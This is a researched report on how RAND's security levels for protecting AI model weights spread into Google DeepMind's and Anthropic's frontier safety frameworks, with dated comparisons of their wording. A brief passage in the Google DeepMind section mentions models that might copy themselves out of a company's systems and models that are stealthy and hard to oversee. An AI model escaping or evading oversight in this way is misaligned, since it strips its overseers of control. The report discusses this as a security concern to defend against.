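# How RAND's AI security levels reached AI developers: industry bodies, think tanks, people and conferences

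## RAND's security levels and what it means for them to spread

RAND's security levels are a scale of five grades, SL1 to SL5, for protecting advanced AI models against theft. The RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation, introduced the scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A system at each grade can probably stop a certain class of attacker, from hobbyists at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. Several AI developers now refer to the scale in their safety policies. RAND has no authority over these companies. Someone may have told them about the scale, their staff may have read the report, or a company may have worked out similar grades for itself.

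### Why developers guard model weights

A developer trains a language model by running vast quantities of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers are the model's weights. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs, who co-wrote the RAND report with others, described the weights as a very long series of numbers, often billions and sometimes trillions, that holds everything the model has learned. In late 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept its weights in a single file of roughly a terabyte. Its chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, estimated in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect that file.

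Someone who copies a model's weights avoids training, the expensive part of making a model. RAND (2024) cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would still need computing hardware and the model's architecture (its structure before training), but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

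Clinton said Anthropic worried less about the commercial loss than about powerful technology in the wrong hands. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that users who trick a model with clever prompts may get unsafe behaviour for a while, whereas a thief can strip out the safeguards and give anyone an unrestricted version.

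The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no publicly confirmed case of such a theft as of December 2025. Models have leaked, however. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, and the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023. Some people doubt that keeping weights secret helps much. A Stanford policy brief quoted by VentureBeat found only limited evidence that openly available weights add to the risk, and William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late to restrict them. RAND's scheme does not depend on who is right, because it applies only to weights that somebody has decided to guard.

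A developer that guards its weights has to decide how much protection each model needs. Several developers have published their answer in a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which model capabilities trigger which safety and security measures. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy on 18 September 2023, and OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. RAND found that these policies often specified the attackers a model should withstand but contained no concrete plan for withstanding them, and it offered its levels as a "rough blueprint" for such a plan.

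### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND published its interim report, a working paper, in 2023, probably in the last months of the year. RAND's citation gives only the year, but VentureBeat called the paper new in an article published after the White House executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The final report followed on 30 May 2024, according to the references in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies. RAND revised the final report in June 2024 to add acknowledgments, correct the formatting and extend an appendix.

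RAND's scheme starts by sorting attackers' operations into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind them. The categories apply to operations rather than organisations, so an accomplished hacker group counts as OC2 when it launches untargeted attacks across the internet, and an intelligence service can mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

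| Category | People and time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
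| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, some of their expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access that took decades to build |

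Each category includes the capabilities of all those below it, and RAND regards the boundaries as thresholds on a continuum. The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their operations rank as OC5.

The security levels turn this list around and describe the defender:

- SL1 is a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
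- SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning attacks of moderate effort or without a particular target (OC2).
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- SL5 is a system for which one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5).

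The definitions do not quantify "likely", and the wording for SL5 is weaker than the rest. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an attempt to turn this top level into detailed requirements, keeps the weaker wording and credits RAND with the term "SL5".

RAND's fixed levels departed from the usual approach in digital security. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used American guide, lets each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepts that this suits a firm that mainly risks its own money. But if a theft could harm the public, it matters that firms may have wildly different ideas of robust security and that governments have no common measure for comparing them. Developers and policymakers therefore have a reason to want a shared scale, whoever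 wrote it.

In July 2026 RAND renamed its original levels "weight security levels" to distinguish them from a new set, "insight security levels". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines the new levels using the same five attackers. They cover the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which leak more easily than weights because they are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how, so "SL4" alone can now be ambiguous.

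### Goals and benchmark measures

Each security level aims to stop a particular class of attacker. For each level, RAND also lists benchmark measures, which are the concrete controls it estimates are the minimum needed to reach that goal. To assign these measures to levels, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and had experts rate how feasible each one is for each class of attacker. The scale ran from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning a chance of success of up to 20 percent. The researchers placed measures against each kind of theft in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1, then adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts, some of whom worked for AI developers.

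Take SL3. Its attacker is either a crew of ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider, for instance a senior member of the research team. RAND puts the two together because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment. The defences overlap only in part, so the SL3 benchmark contains the measures for both. The goal is that an attempt of either kind will probably fail. RAND's list of measures is long and includes everything from SL1 and SL2, but these three show how it works:

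- Staff with permission to use the weights do so only through a software interface that makes copying difficult. A researcher can run experiments on the model without ever handling the file.
- Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. A disgruntled employee cannot then act alone, and neither can a criminal with one stolen password.
- Two independent layers of security protect the weights, on the assumption that an attacker at this level will get through one of them.

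The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company therefore starts defending its weights against its own employees at SL3.

A developer could install every control on the SL3 list and still miss that level's goal if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a badly protected server. Another could reach the goal with a somewhat different set of controls. RAND allows for this by describing the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects them to need correction. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed on details at SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

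Two companies that both promise "SL3" may therefore be promising different things. One may mean that it will stop a certain kind of attacker however it chooses, and the other that it will install a specific list of controls. The second promise is easier for an outsider to check, because they can go through the list item by item if the company gives them access.

### Four degrees of uptake

A developer can adopt RAND's work to four degrees. It can cite RAND, map its own tiers onto RAND's, require a RAND level for a given capability, or actually secure its systems to that level.

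A developer can cite RAND's report without adopting any of its security levels. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) refers readers to the report for a detailed overview and describes defences such as strict limits on access, but doesn't adopt a level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, quotes a company that went a little further and promised security measures "based on recommendations in RAND's" report, also without naming a level. A citation in a reference list or policy shows that somebody at the company knew of the report. It can also suggest which version they read. The company quoted in the review calls the report "Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights", the title of RAND's interim version (the final title has "AI"), so its staff may have worked from the earlier text.

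Mapping means that a developer keeps its own tiers and states which RAND level each one resembles. It does this in its frontier safety framework or in a document that explains the framework. A mapping shows that the developer has compared the two scales, but not which came first in its thinking. The developer has to make the comparison itself. For example, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the security goal that Anthropic set for models at its third safety level, ASL-3: non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states should be able to do so only at significant expense. A reader can match this goal to SL3, but the passage doesn't count as a mapping by Anthropic because it contains none of RAND's terms.

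A requirement commits the developer to a security level once a model reaches a certain capability. A framework might, for example, commit a company to SL3 before it deploys a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. RAND leaves it to others to decide which models need which level. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, its scheme describes what an organisation would probably need to do if it wanted to protect an asset against a given adversary. A requirement in a framework is therefore good evidence that the developer has adopted RAND's scale, but it is no evidence that RAND influenced the developer's choice of capability threshold. The exact wording of the requirement also matters, since it may refer to the level's goal, its benchmark measures or both.

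RAND's levels protect model weights only when developers run their security to them, and outsiders can rarely see whether they do. Outsiders would need an auditor's findings, the results of simulated break-ins or an inspection by a government agency. Companies have good reason to keep such evidence private because it would help an attacker, and RAND accepts that developers hold security information they cannot responsibly share. Even with full access, it would be hard to judge whether a real system meets a level. RAND calls that judgement "challenging and even controversial", and it gets harder towards the top of the scale, where experts disagree about what works.

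No theft of weights had been confirmed up to December 2025, but this is weak evidence that security is strong. A capable intruder can copy weights and leave the original file untouched, as SecurityWeek points out, so the owner may never notice. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Attackers may also not have tried very hard by then.

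Other dangerous industries verify compliance with their security standards. RAND later studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce theirs, and named this verification as one of four foundations of an effective regime, along with capable institutions, clear requirements and enforcement. A developer's own statement that it has reached SL3 gives weaker assurance than verified compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some companies promise to secure their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is the goal of SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

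The degrees need not come in order. A company with an experienced security team could meet the SL3 standard without ever mentioning RAND, and another could write SL4 into its framework years before it can meet that standard.

### Three explanations

A developer could have come to use security levels like RAND's in three ways. RAND's terms may have reached it through a channel, meaning a person or body that passed them on, such as an adviser who changed jobs, an industry association or a working group. Its staff may have taken the levels directly from the published report. Or it may have developed similar tiers through its own reasoning, with little influence from RAND.

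Dates can sometimes rule out direct reading, since a policy cannot draw on a text that RAND had not yet published. They are less useful for ruling out influence through other channels, because RAND consulted developers' staff before it published anything. Resemblance is also weak evidence. RAND says its levels align with voluntary policies that developers already had, so a company whose tiers look like RAND's may have had them first. Vocabulary is a better guide. A framework that uses the term OC3 almost certainly derives it from RAND, but a promise to stop criminals and not states may have another source, because security specialists graded attackers by their resources well before 2023. Even the abbreviation SL is not conclusive, because ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems that RAND cites, has its own security levels.

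## Which developers use the levels, and since when

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both refer to RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind picks a level for each dangerous capability that a model might reach. Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole AI industry, but sets out its own security plans separately, without using RAND's levels.

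Anthropic mentioned RAND's work in September 2023, before the report was published, and Google DeepMind's framework has referred to it since the first version in May 2024. Both companies have changed their wording several times. Their practice doesn't show what OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, G42, Magic or NVIDIA do, so each of those developers has to be judged by its own policy.

### Google DeepMind's own tiers, May 2024

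Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The company set out five levels of protection for model weights, numbered 0 to 4, and listed the approximate RAND equivalent for four of them.

| Google DeepMind's level | Main protection | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: status quo | Standard industry controls, such as multi-factor authentication and simulated attacks | None given |
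| 1: controlled access | Few people can reach the raw weights of the most valuable models, and models in development are kept apart from those in use | L3 |
| 2: lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach raw weights alone, unless the business needs an exception | L3 to L4 |
| 3: high-trust developer environments | Staff reach models only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations that keep detailed logs | L4 |
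| 4: advanced protection | People generally cannot reach the weights at all, even with a colleague's approval | L5 |

The company cited RAND's interim report and wrote "L3" where the final report, published thirteen days later, has "SL3". Text copied from the PDF can show a level "L3.5", but no such level exists, and the 5 is a footnote number.

Google DeepMind based these tiers on engineering changes to its own systems, whereas RAND starts with an attacker and asks what would stop them. The top tier, for example, calls for Google's in-house AI chips to support confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. None of the tiers matches RAND's L1 or L2, and one straddles L3 and L4. A company that began with RAND's five levels would probably have produced tiers that matched them more closely, so the engineers may well have drawn up their own plan and added the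 RAND equivalents afterwards. The two efforts were not wholly separate, however, since RAND had consulted Google DeepMind's security chief.

Google DeepMind's security levels match RAND's least closely at the top. The company expected its level 4 to make things difficult "even for well-funded adversaries". Dedicated hardware and restricted access go part of the way towards RAND's top level, but the company gave no argument that they would stop an OC5 operation.

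Version 1.0 also left open which models needed which level. It listed capabilities that might be dangerous, such as helping an amateur develop a known biological threat, with a plan to match them to security levels later. Under the four degrees of uptake, Version 1.0 was a mapping without a requirement.

### RAND's levels replace the company's own, 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* and dropped its own security tiers. For each capability threshold, the new version recommended security "generally aligned with" a numbered RAND level (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind kept this arrangement in version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), issued on 22 September 2025, and in version 3.1, issued on 17 April 2026.

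| What the model can do | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Give substantial help with severe cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a scale that causes severe harm | No threshold | SL2 | SL2+ |
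| Speed up AI progress substantially | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

The versions are easy to misread because Google DeepMind changed scales. Its "Security Level 2" meant roughly RAND L3 to L4 in May 2024, but in September 2025 it meant RAND's SL2, which is a good deal weaker. The weakest tier that the company compared with RAND's levels in May 2024 was at L3, whereas in September 2025 it considered SL2 enough for a model that could help someone cause a mass-casualty event. It did not formally lower a requirement, because version 1.0 had not assigned any levels to capabilities.

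Google DeepMind reasoned that a model that helps people with few resources build weapons is most useful to those people, who are unlikely to be able to steal it from a well-defended company. In version 3.0 it used RAND's terms, writing that these people are unlikely to pose a theft threat at the level of OC3 groups. The argument is weaker if one person steals the model and another uses it. A criminal gang could sell the weights or post them online, making them available to amateurs too. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging.

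The company gave other reasons for the remaining thresholds. A state might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but defenders could use AI too, and stronger security would slow innovation. Manipulation causes harm slowly enough for society to respond. But anyone with a model that can automate AI research and enough computing power might quickly build something far more dangerous, so the company accepted that exceptional security was justified there despite substantial drawbacks.

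In all three later versions, Google DeepMind followed RAND's goals but not its benchmark measures. The company explained in February 2025 that security research was moving quickly and that it expected the concrete measures for each level to change. Version 3.0 makes the same point at greater length, citing a page of RAND's final report and RAND's own warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime. This is a fair reading of RAND, but it makes the promise harder to check. In 2024, an outsider could have asked whether staff really worked on tamper-resistant machines. The later versions mostly list controls that a level "may include", so the company could leave one out and still claim the level.

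Another note in version 3.0 concerns models that can accelerate AI research. One danger is that humans fail to control such a model, which might copy itself out of the company's systems. Google DeepMind acknowledged that RAND's levels, which were designed to stop people from stealing weights, were not specifically designed for this case. It said it used them anyway as "the most useful reference in this area", and it repeated the note in version 3.1. This is one of the few explanations a developer has given for choosing RAND's scale.

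### Security Level 2+

Version 3.1 introduced a level that RAND doesn't have. Google DeepMind defines Security Level 2+ as RAND's SL2 plus further measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. It gives examples of what these measures may include:

- a dedicated team for insider risk, with background checks and identity verification for staff who have sensitive access
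- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing any input that the company does not trust
- simulated attacks that imitate a well-resourced adversary
- an active search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

The new level replaced SL2 for the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds. It was a real increase, because SL2 does not cover insiders.

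It is less clear why Google DeepMind did not raise these thresholds to SL3, which RAND defines by the same two kinds of attacker, criminal groups and insiders. The company keeps SL3 as a separate, stricter level, at which it may add measures to harden its infrastructure, prevent data from leaving and stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. RAND's SL3 benchmark also includes approval by more than one person. A company at SL2+ therefore takes steps against the attackers that define SL3 but does not claim that those attackers would probably fail.

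This fits Google DeepMind's argument, made in every version since February 2025, that for cyberattack capabilities the benefits of security beyond SL2 did not justify the harm to innovation. Researchers work more slowly if they need a colleague's permission to access a model, and with SL2+ the company could add background checks and threat hunting without slowing them in this way. The term "SL2+" is useful for describing what the company plans to do, but less so for comparing companies, because RAND has published no goal or benchmark for it and another developer could define its own "2+" quite differently.

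The April 2026 framework departs from RAND in two further ways. The company now wants its security to prevent unauthorised changes to weights as well as theft. It also added a lower set of thresholds, for models that pose a significant but not severe risk, and recommends no RAND level for these. For example, at the threshold for stealthy, hard-to-oversee models, the company need only judge that its security is adequate.

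### How far Google DeepMind has bound itself

Google DeepMind describes its levels as recommendations. Each is the minimum it thinks all frontier developers should apply to a model at the corresponding threshold. It says the recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them, and it stresses this most for SL4.

Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has also used the levels in its own decisions. It will accept the risk of developing or deploying a model past a threshold if the security of the weights has reached the recommended level. It may also accept the risk if it judges its security adequate anyway, for example because it matches the protection that others give to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

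Google DeepMind's framework would allow it to protect a model below SL3 if a competitor protected a similar one at SL2. The company could reason that thieves would target the competitor first and that SL3 for its own model would achieve little. Google DeepMind has gone beyond mapping to RAND's levels and now requires one by default, but it has kept considerable freedom to depart from that requirement.

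### Anthropic's promise of September 2023

Anthropic's tiers are older than RAND's published levels. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). A higher level means a more dangerous model and stricter safeguards, including security. At ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its models at the time, the security goal was to resist opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, it was to keep out non-state attackers and make theft expensive for state attackers.

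These goals resemble SL2 and SL3, but the numbers did not come from RAND and the contents differ. Anthropic promised a programme to detect insider threats at ASL-2, while RAND does not expect one until SL3. Anthropic's levels also covered a model escaping by itself, which RAND's scale does not cover.

The detailed security commitments in Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) mention RAND. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2024, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quoted the original text with page references. Anthropic said there that its summary of ASL-3 security measures was based on the forthcoming RAND report. It also committed, once the report was out, to publish a more comprehensive list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented.

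Anthropic described RAND's work as "forthcoming" in its first mention, so its staff based their summary on that work before they could have read the published report. They must have seen a draft or spoken to someone involved. Anything the company wrote later could have drawn on the published report.

Whether Anthropic kept its promise is a matter of interpretation. According to the same commenter, RAND's report came out in late May 2024 and the list never appeared. But on 15 October 2024 Anthropic published a description of its planned ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic (2026) still carries on its policy page. The security part has 17 headings. Among other things, the company planned to:

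- require more than one person to authorise access to the weights, and grant that access only temporarily
- give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights
- plant fake model weights to expose intruders
- search its offices for hidden surveillance devices

This list of security measures is more comprehensive, and it appeared after RAND's report. Its first two items match measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark. But Anthropic had promised a list of measures it had implemented, and these were plans. The company called its descriptions non-binding, though it added that many of the measures were already in place. It did not mention RAND or present the list as the promised one. Anthropic later issued a report on its approach to achieving the ASL-3 standards, but by then the original commitment was no longer part of its policy. On balance, Anthropic published much of what it had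 promised, but late and in a weaker form, and the commenter was right that it never published a list under the terms it had set.

### A reference among others, 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), rewritten that October, sets out what the company must show before it can claim to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard. One requirement is to align "where appropriate" with existing guidance on securing model weights. The guidance it lists starts with RAND's final report, followed by advice from government cybersecurity agencies, several industry initiatives and general security standards. The ASL-3 standard itself assigns no RAND level. This counts as a citation on the four degrees of uptake, and is a lighter use of RAND than Google DeepMind had made five months earlier.

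Two details suggest that the drafters had looked at the report closely. The first is a change in Anthropic's wording. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to "harden security against opportunistic attackers" at ASL-2. In 2024, after RAND had defined SL2 as a system that can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, Anthropic wanted a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". The shared phrase is short and could be a coincidence, but it is an odd way to put the thought.

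The second detail is the link to the report, which still carries the tags RAND added for a Twitter thread. Anthropic evidently got the link from RAND's announcement, either directly or through someone who had copied it from there. The link doesn't show how Anthropic first heard of the report, because the company had already known about it for at least eight months when RAND published it.

Anthropic defined the boundary of ASL-3 in its own words, by listing the kinds of attacker its security should withstand: activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees and states that attack widely without a specific target. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. RAND draws a similar line between SL3 and SL4, but defines attackers by their staff, time and money. Anthropic also expected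 the standard to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard became less similar to SL3 on 14 May 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the wording on RAND but revised a footnote to narrow the range of insiders the standard must protect against. Previously, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excludes anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees without such access.

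SL3 requires protection against the employees whom Anthropic excluded, who are the ones best placed to steal the weights. A company could therefore meet the ASL-3 standard of May 2025 and fall short of SL3. Readers who equate the two because the numbers match, or because of Anthropic's original goal, overstate what the company promised. ASL-3's requirements had moved closer to what Google DeepMind would later call SL2+, with solid protection against criminals, some protection against insiders and no claim to SL3.

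### SL4 as advice to the industry, 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy again on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic says it made the change because, if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

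According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's announcement, the company feared that it could not meet the requirements of its higher safety levels alone. It cited RAND's report for the view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. RAND's 2024 judgement was narrower, because it concerned SL5 and not SL4. The report is therefore a good reason for a company not to promise to reach SL5 on its own, but a weaker reason not to promise SL4.

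In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model. The first could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The second could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy or AI.

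Anthropic says security should be strong enough to resist the most capable plausible attacker who is not bound by a credible safety regime. The level it needs therefore depends on who has joined such a regime. If two developers, or two states, both joined, they would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. RAND's levels don't depend on such agreements, and an SL4 system has to resist the same class of attacker whether or not they exist. Anthropic thus uses SL4 as an estimate of what its goal would currently require.

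The estimate for automated research looks low by RAND's definitions. Anthropic wants a developer to show that stolen weights would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including users backed by top-tier states. If such a state made the theft a top priority, that would be an OC5 operation, which SL4 is not meant to stop. A developer would need either SL5 or a reason to think that the state would not try, such as the safety regime that Anthropic hopes for.

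Anthropic's own plan for novel weapons is more modest than the industry recommendations. It promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it will extend to more uses of the model. Its plan for automated research is more ambitious, with "moonshot" security projects that will explore unconventional ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers. According to its policy page, it had launched these projects by 2 April 2026. They do not guarantee that level of protection, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It has promised to stay in line with them if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

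In May 2025 Anthropic said that it would require at least its ASL-4 Security Standard, designed to protect against theft by states, before it had a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. That commitment did not refer to a RAND level. Fourteen months later Anthropic did cite a RAND level but had dropped the unconditional commitment, so its greater use of RAND's terms did not mean that it had promised more security.

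### The record by date

| Date | Framework | Wording on RAND | Degree of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Bases a summary of ASL-3 measures on the forthcoming report and promises a fuller list after publication | Citation |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | Marks its own levels 1 to 4 as approximately L3, L3 to L4, L4 and L5 | Mapping |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Lists the final report among guidance to align with "where appropriate" | Citation |
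| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Recommends SL2, SL3 or SL4 for each misuse threshold | Requirement, phrased as a recommendation |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Unchanged | Citation |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Aligns its security levels with RAND's goals and uses the term OC3 | Requirement with exceptions |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Adds Security Level 2+ | Requirement with exceptions |
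| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" to the industry | Recommendation without a unilateral commitment |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic agree most closely on automated AI research. Both think a model with this capability needs about SL4, and both say the whole field has to act. Google DeepMind named the level first, but Anthropic had wanted protection against states for such a model since at least October 2024, when it said it expected to need a higher standard than ASL-3. The two companies may therefore have had similar views before they both referred to SL4.

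Neither company's policy proves that the company has reached the fourth degree of uptake, actual security at a RAND level. Google DeepMind says Google tests its security infrastructure with simulated break-ins and that its protection may often exceed the recommended levels, but it gives no results. Anthropic plans to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to have outside experts review them, with sensitive details removed. The public could learn more from such a review than from any change in a policy's wording, if the reviewers see enough of the company's security to judge it against a stated level.

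## How developers' own staff helped to make the levels

RAND sought advice from people at AI companies while it was developing its security levels. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*) that his team did not have "remotely all of the information" it needed, so it consulted AI companies, other security specialists and national security experts in several countries. Some of these people worked on attacking computer systems and others on defending them.

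Nevo said the work took more than a year. The final report came out on 30 May 2024, so his team must have started before June 2023. Anthropic first mentioned the forthcoming report in its September 2023 policy, so RAND had more than three months before then to consult the company's staff.

### Who RAND interviewed

RAND interviewed 32 experts.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
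| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
| Government national security staff specialising in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
| Specialists in insider threats | 2 |

Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked for AI developers, and another four had previously done so. RAND describes the interviews as a primary source for the report, particularly for its benchmark measures and recommendations.

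The interviewers asked which methods of theft developers should worry about, which ones they underrated and which defences deserved priority. They wanted the experts to consider benefits as well as costs, including any harm to productivity. They also asked "What would make the report more useful for you?", which let a developer's security chief shape the report as a future user. Finally, they asked whom else they should talk to and whether the expert would review drafts.

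RAND wrote the report for both developers and policymakers. It hoped people inside and outside the companies would share an understanding of how a developer's security measures translate into actual security, so that policymakers could discuss those measures with developers. On the day of publication, RAND featured the report in *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), an issue of its newsletter for "policy people".

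### Drafts, ratings and workshops

RAND first consulted experts to develop the five attacker categories, which were intended as a common vocabulary for the rest of the work. It then compiled ways of stealing weights from published literature and the experts' suggestions, and looked for a real attack that had used each one. If it found no public evidence of such an attack, it listed the method only if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several testified that attackers had already used it in secret.

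The experts next rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Each score estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. Success meant getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed further steps to copy them. RAND collected initial estimates, showed the experts the provisional scores so they could correct them, and then held in-person workshops where they could discuss the scores together.

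Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Each published score is therefore what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not an average of 32 votes. RAND also overruled opinions that contradicted the evidence, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not carry out an attack that its members had already carried out.

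Under RAND's rule, a defence belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for the method it guards against. Bribing an employee scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 (a 60 to 80 percent chance of success) for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5, so defences against bribery belong in SL3. Getting an accomplice hired by the company scored 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences against this belong in SL4. A security chief who persuaded RAND to raise that OC3 score from 1 to 2 could have moved those defences down to SL3, making SL3 more demanding.

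RAND then circulated successive versions of the benchmark measures. Experts could propose adding or removing a measure, changing its definition or moving it to another level. Where they disagreed, RAND looked for a reasonable compromise, without a fixed formula. Two measures show how differently this could turn out:

- Confidential computing was still immature on the chips that run AI models. RAND nevertheless included it at SL4, where available, because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.
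- Honeypots are decoys that alert the security team when someone touches them. Many experts thought them ineffective, but RAND included them at SL3.

The honeypot decision suggests that RAND made the final decisions. Developers' staff advised on the report but did not write it, and neither of its formal peer reviewers worked for a developer. One was at RAND and the other at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. RAND published only the combined scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers' staff influenced the levels in a particular direction.

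The experts agreed more about conventional hacking than about physical break-ins, compromised suppliers or the recruitment of insiders. As with the benchmark measures, they disagreed most about attacks by states. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the evidence clearly ruled out one extreme view, that standard industry practice would stop the most capable states. He called the opposite view, that nothing could stop them, somewhat overstated, because states had failed to obtain some information they were known to want.

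A consultant who went through this process could have learned the attacker categories and the levels well before the public did. RAND's follow-up varied from person to person, so some consultants may not have seen every draft.

### The consultants RAND named

RAND thanks 18 experts by name and others who did not opt to be named. Even if it interviewed all 18, at least 14 of its 32 interviewees remain anonymous. RAND doesn't list the named experts' employers, so their links to developers have to be traced through other sources. At least seven of the 18 have worked for a developer or for Google's cloud business, but only two of them can be confirmed as working for a developer at the time.

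When VentureBeat interviewed Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, in December 2023, he had been at the company for nine months, after 11 years at Google. He therefore joined in about March 2023 and was in the post when RAND published its interim report.

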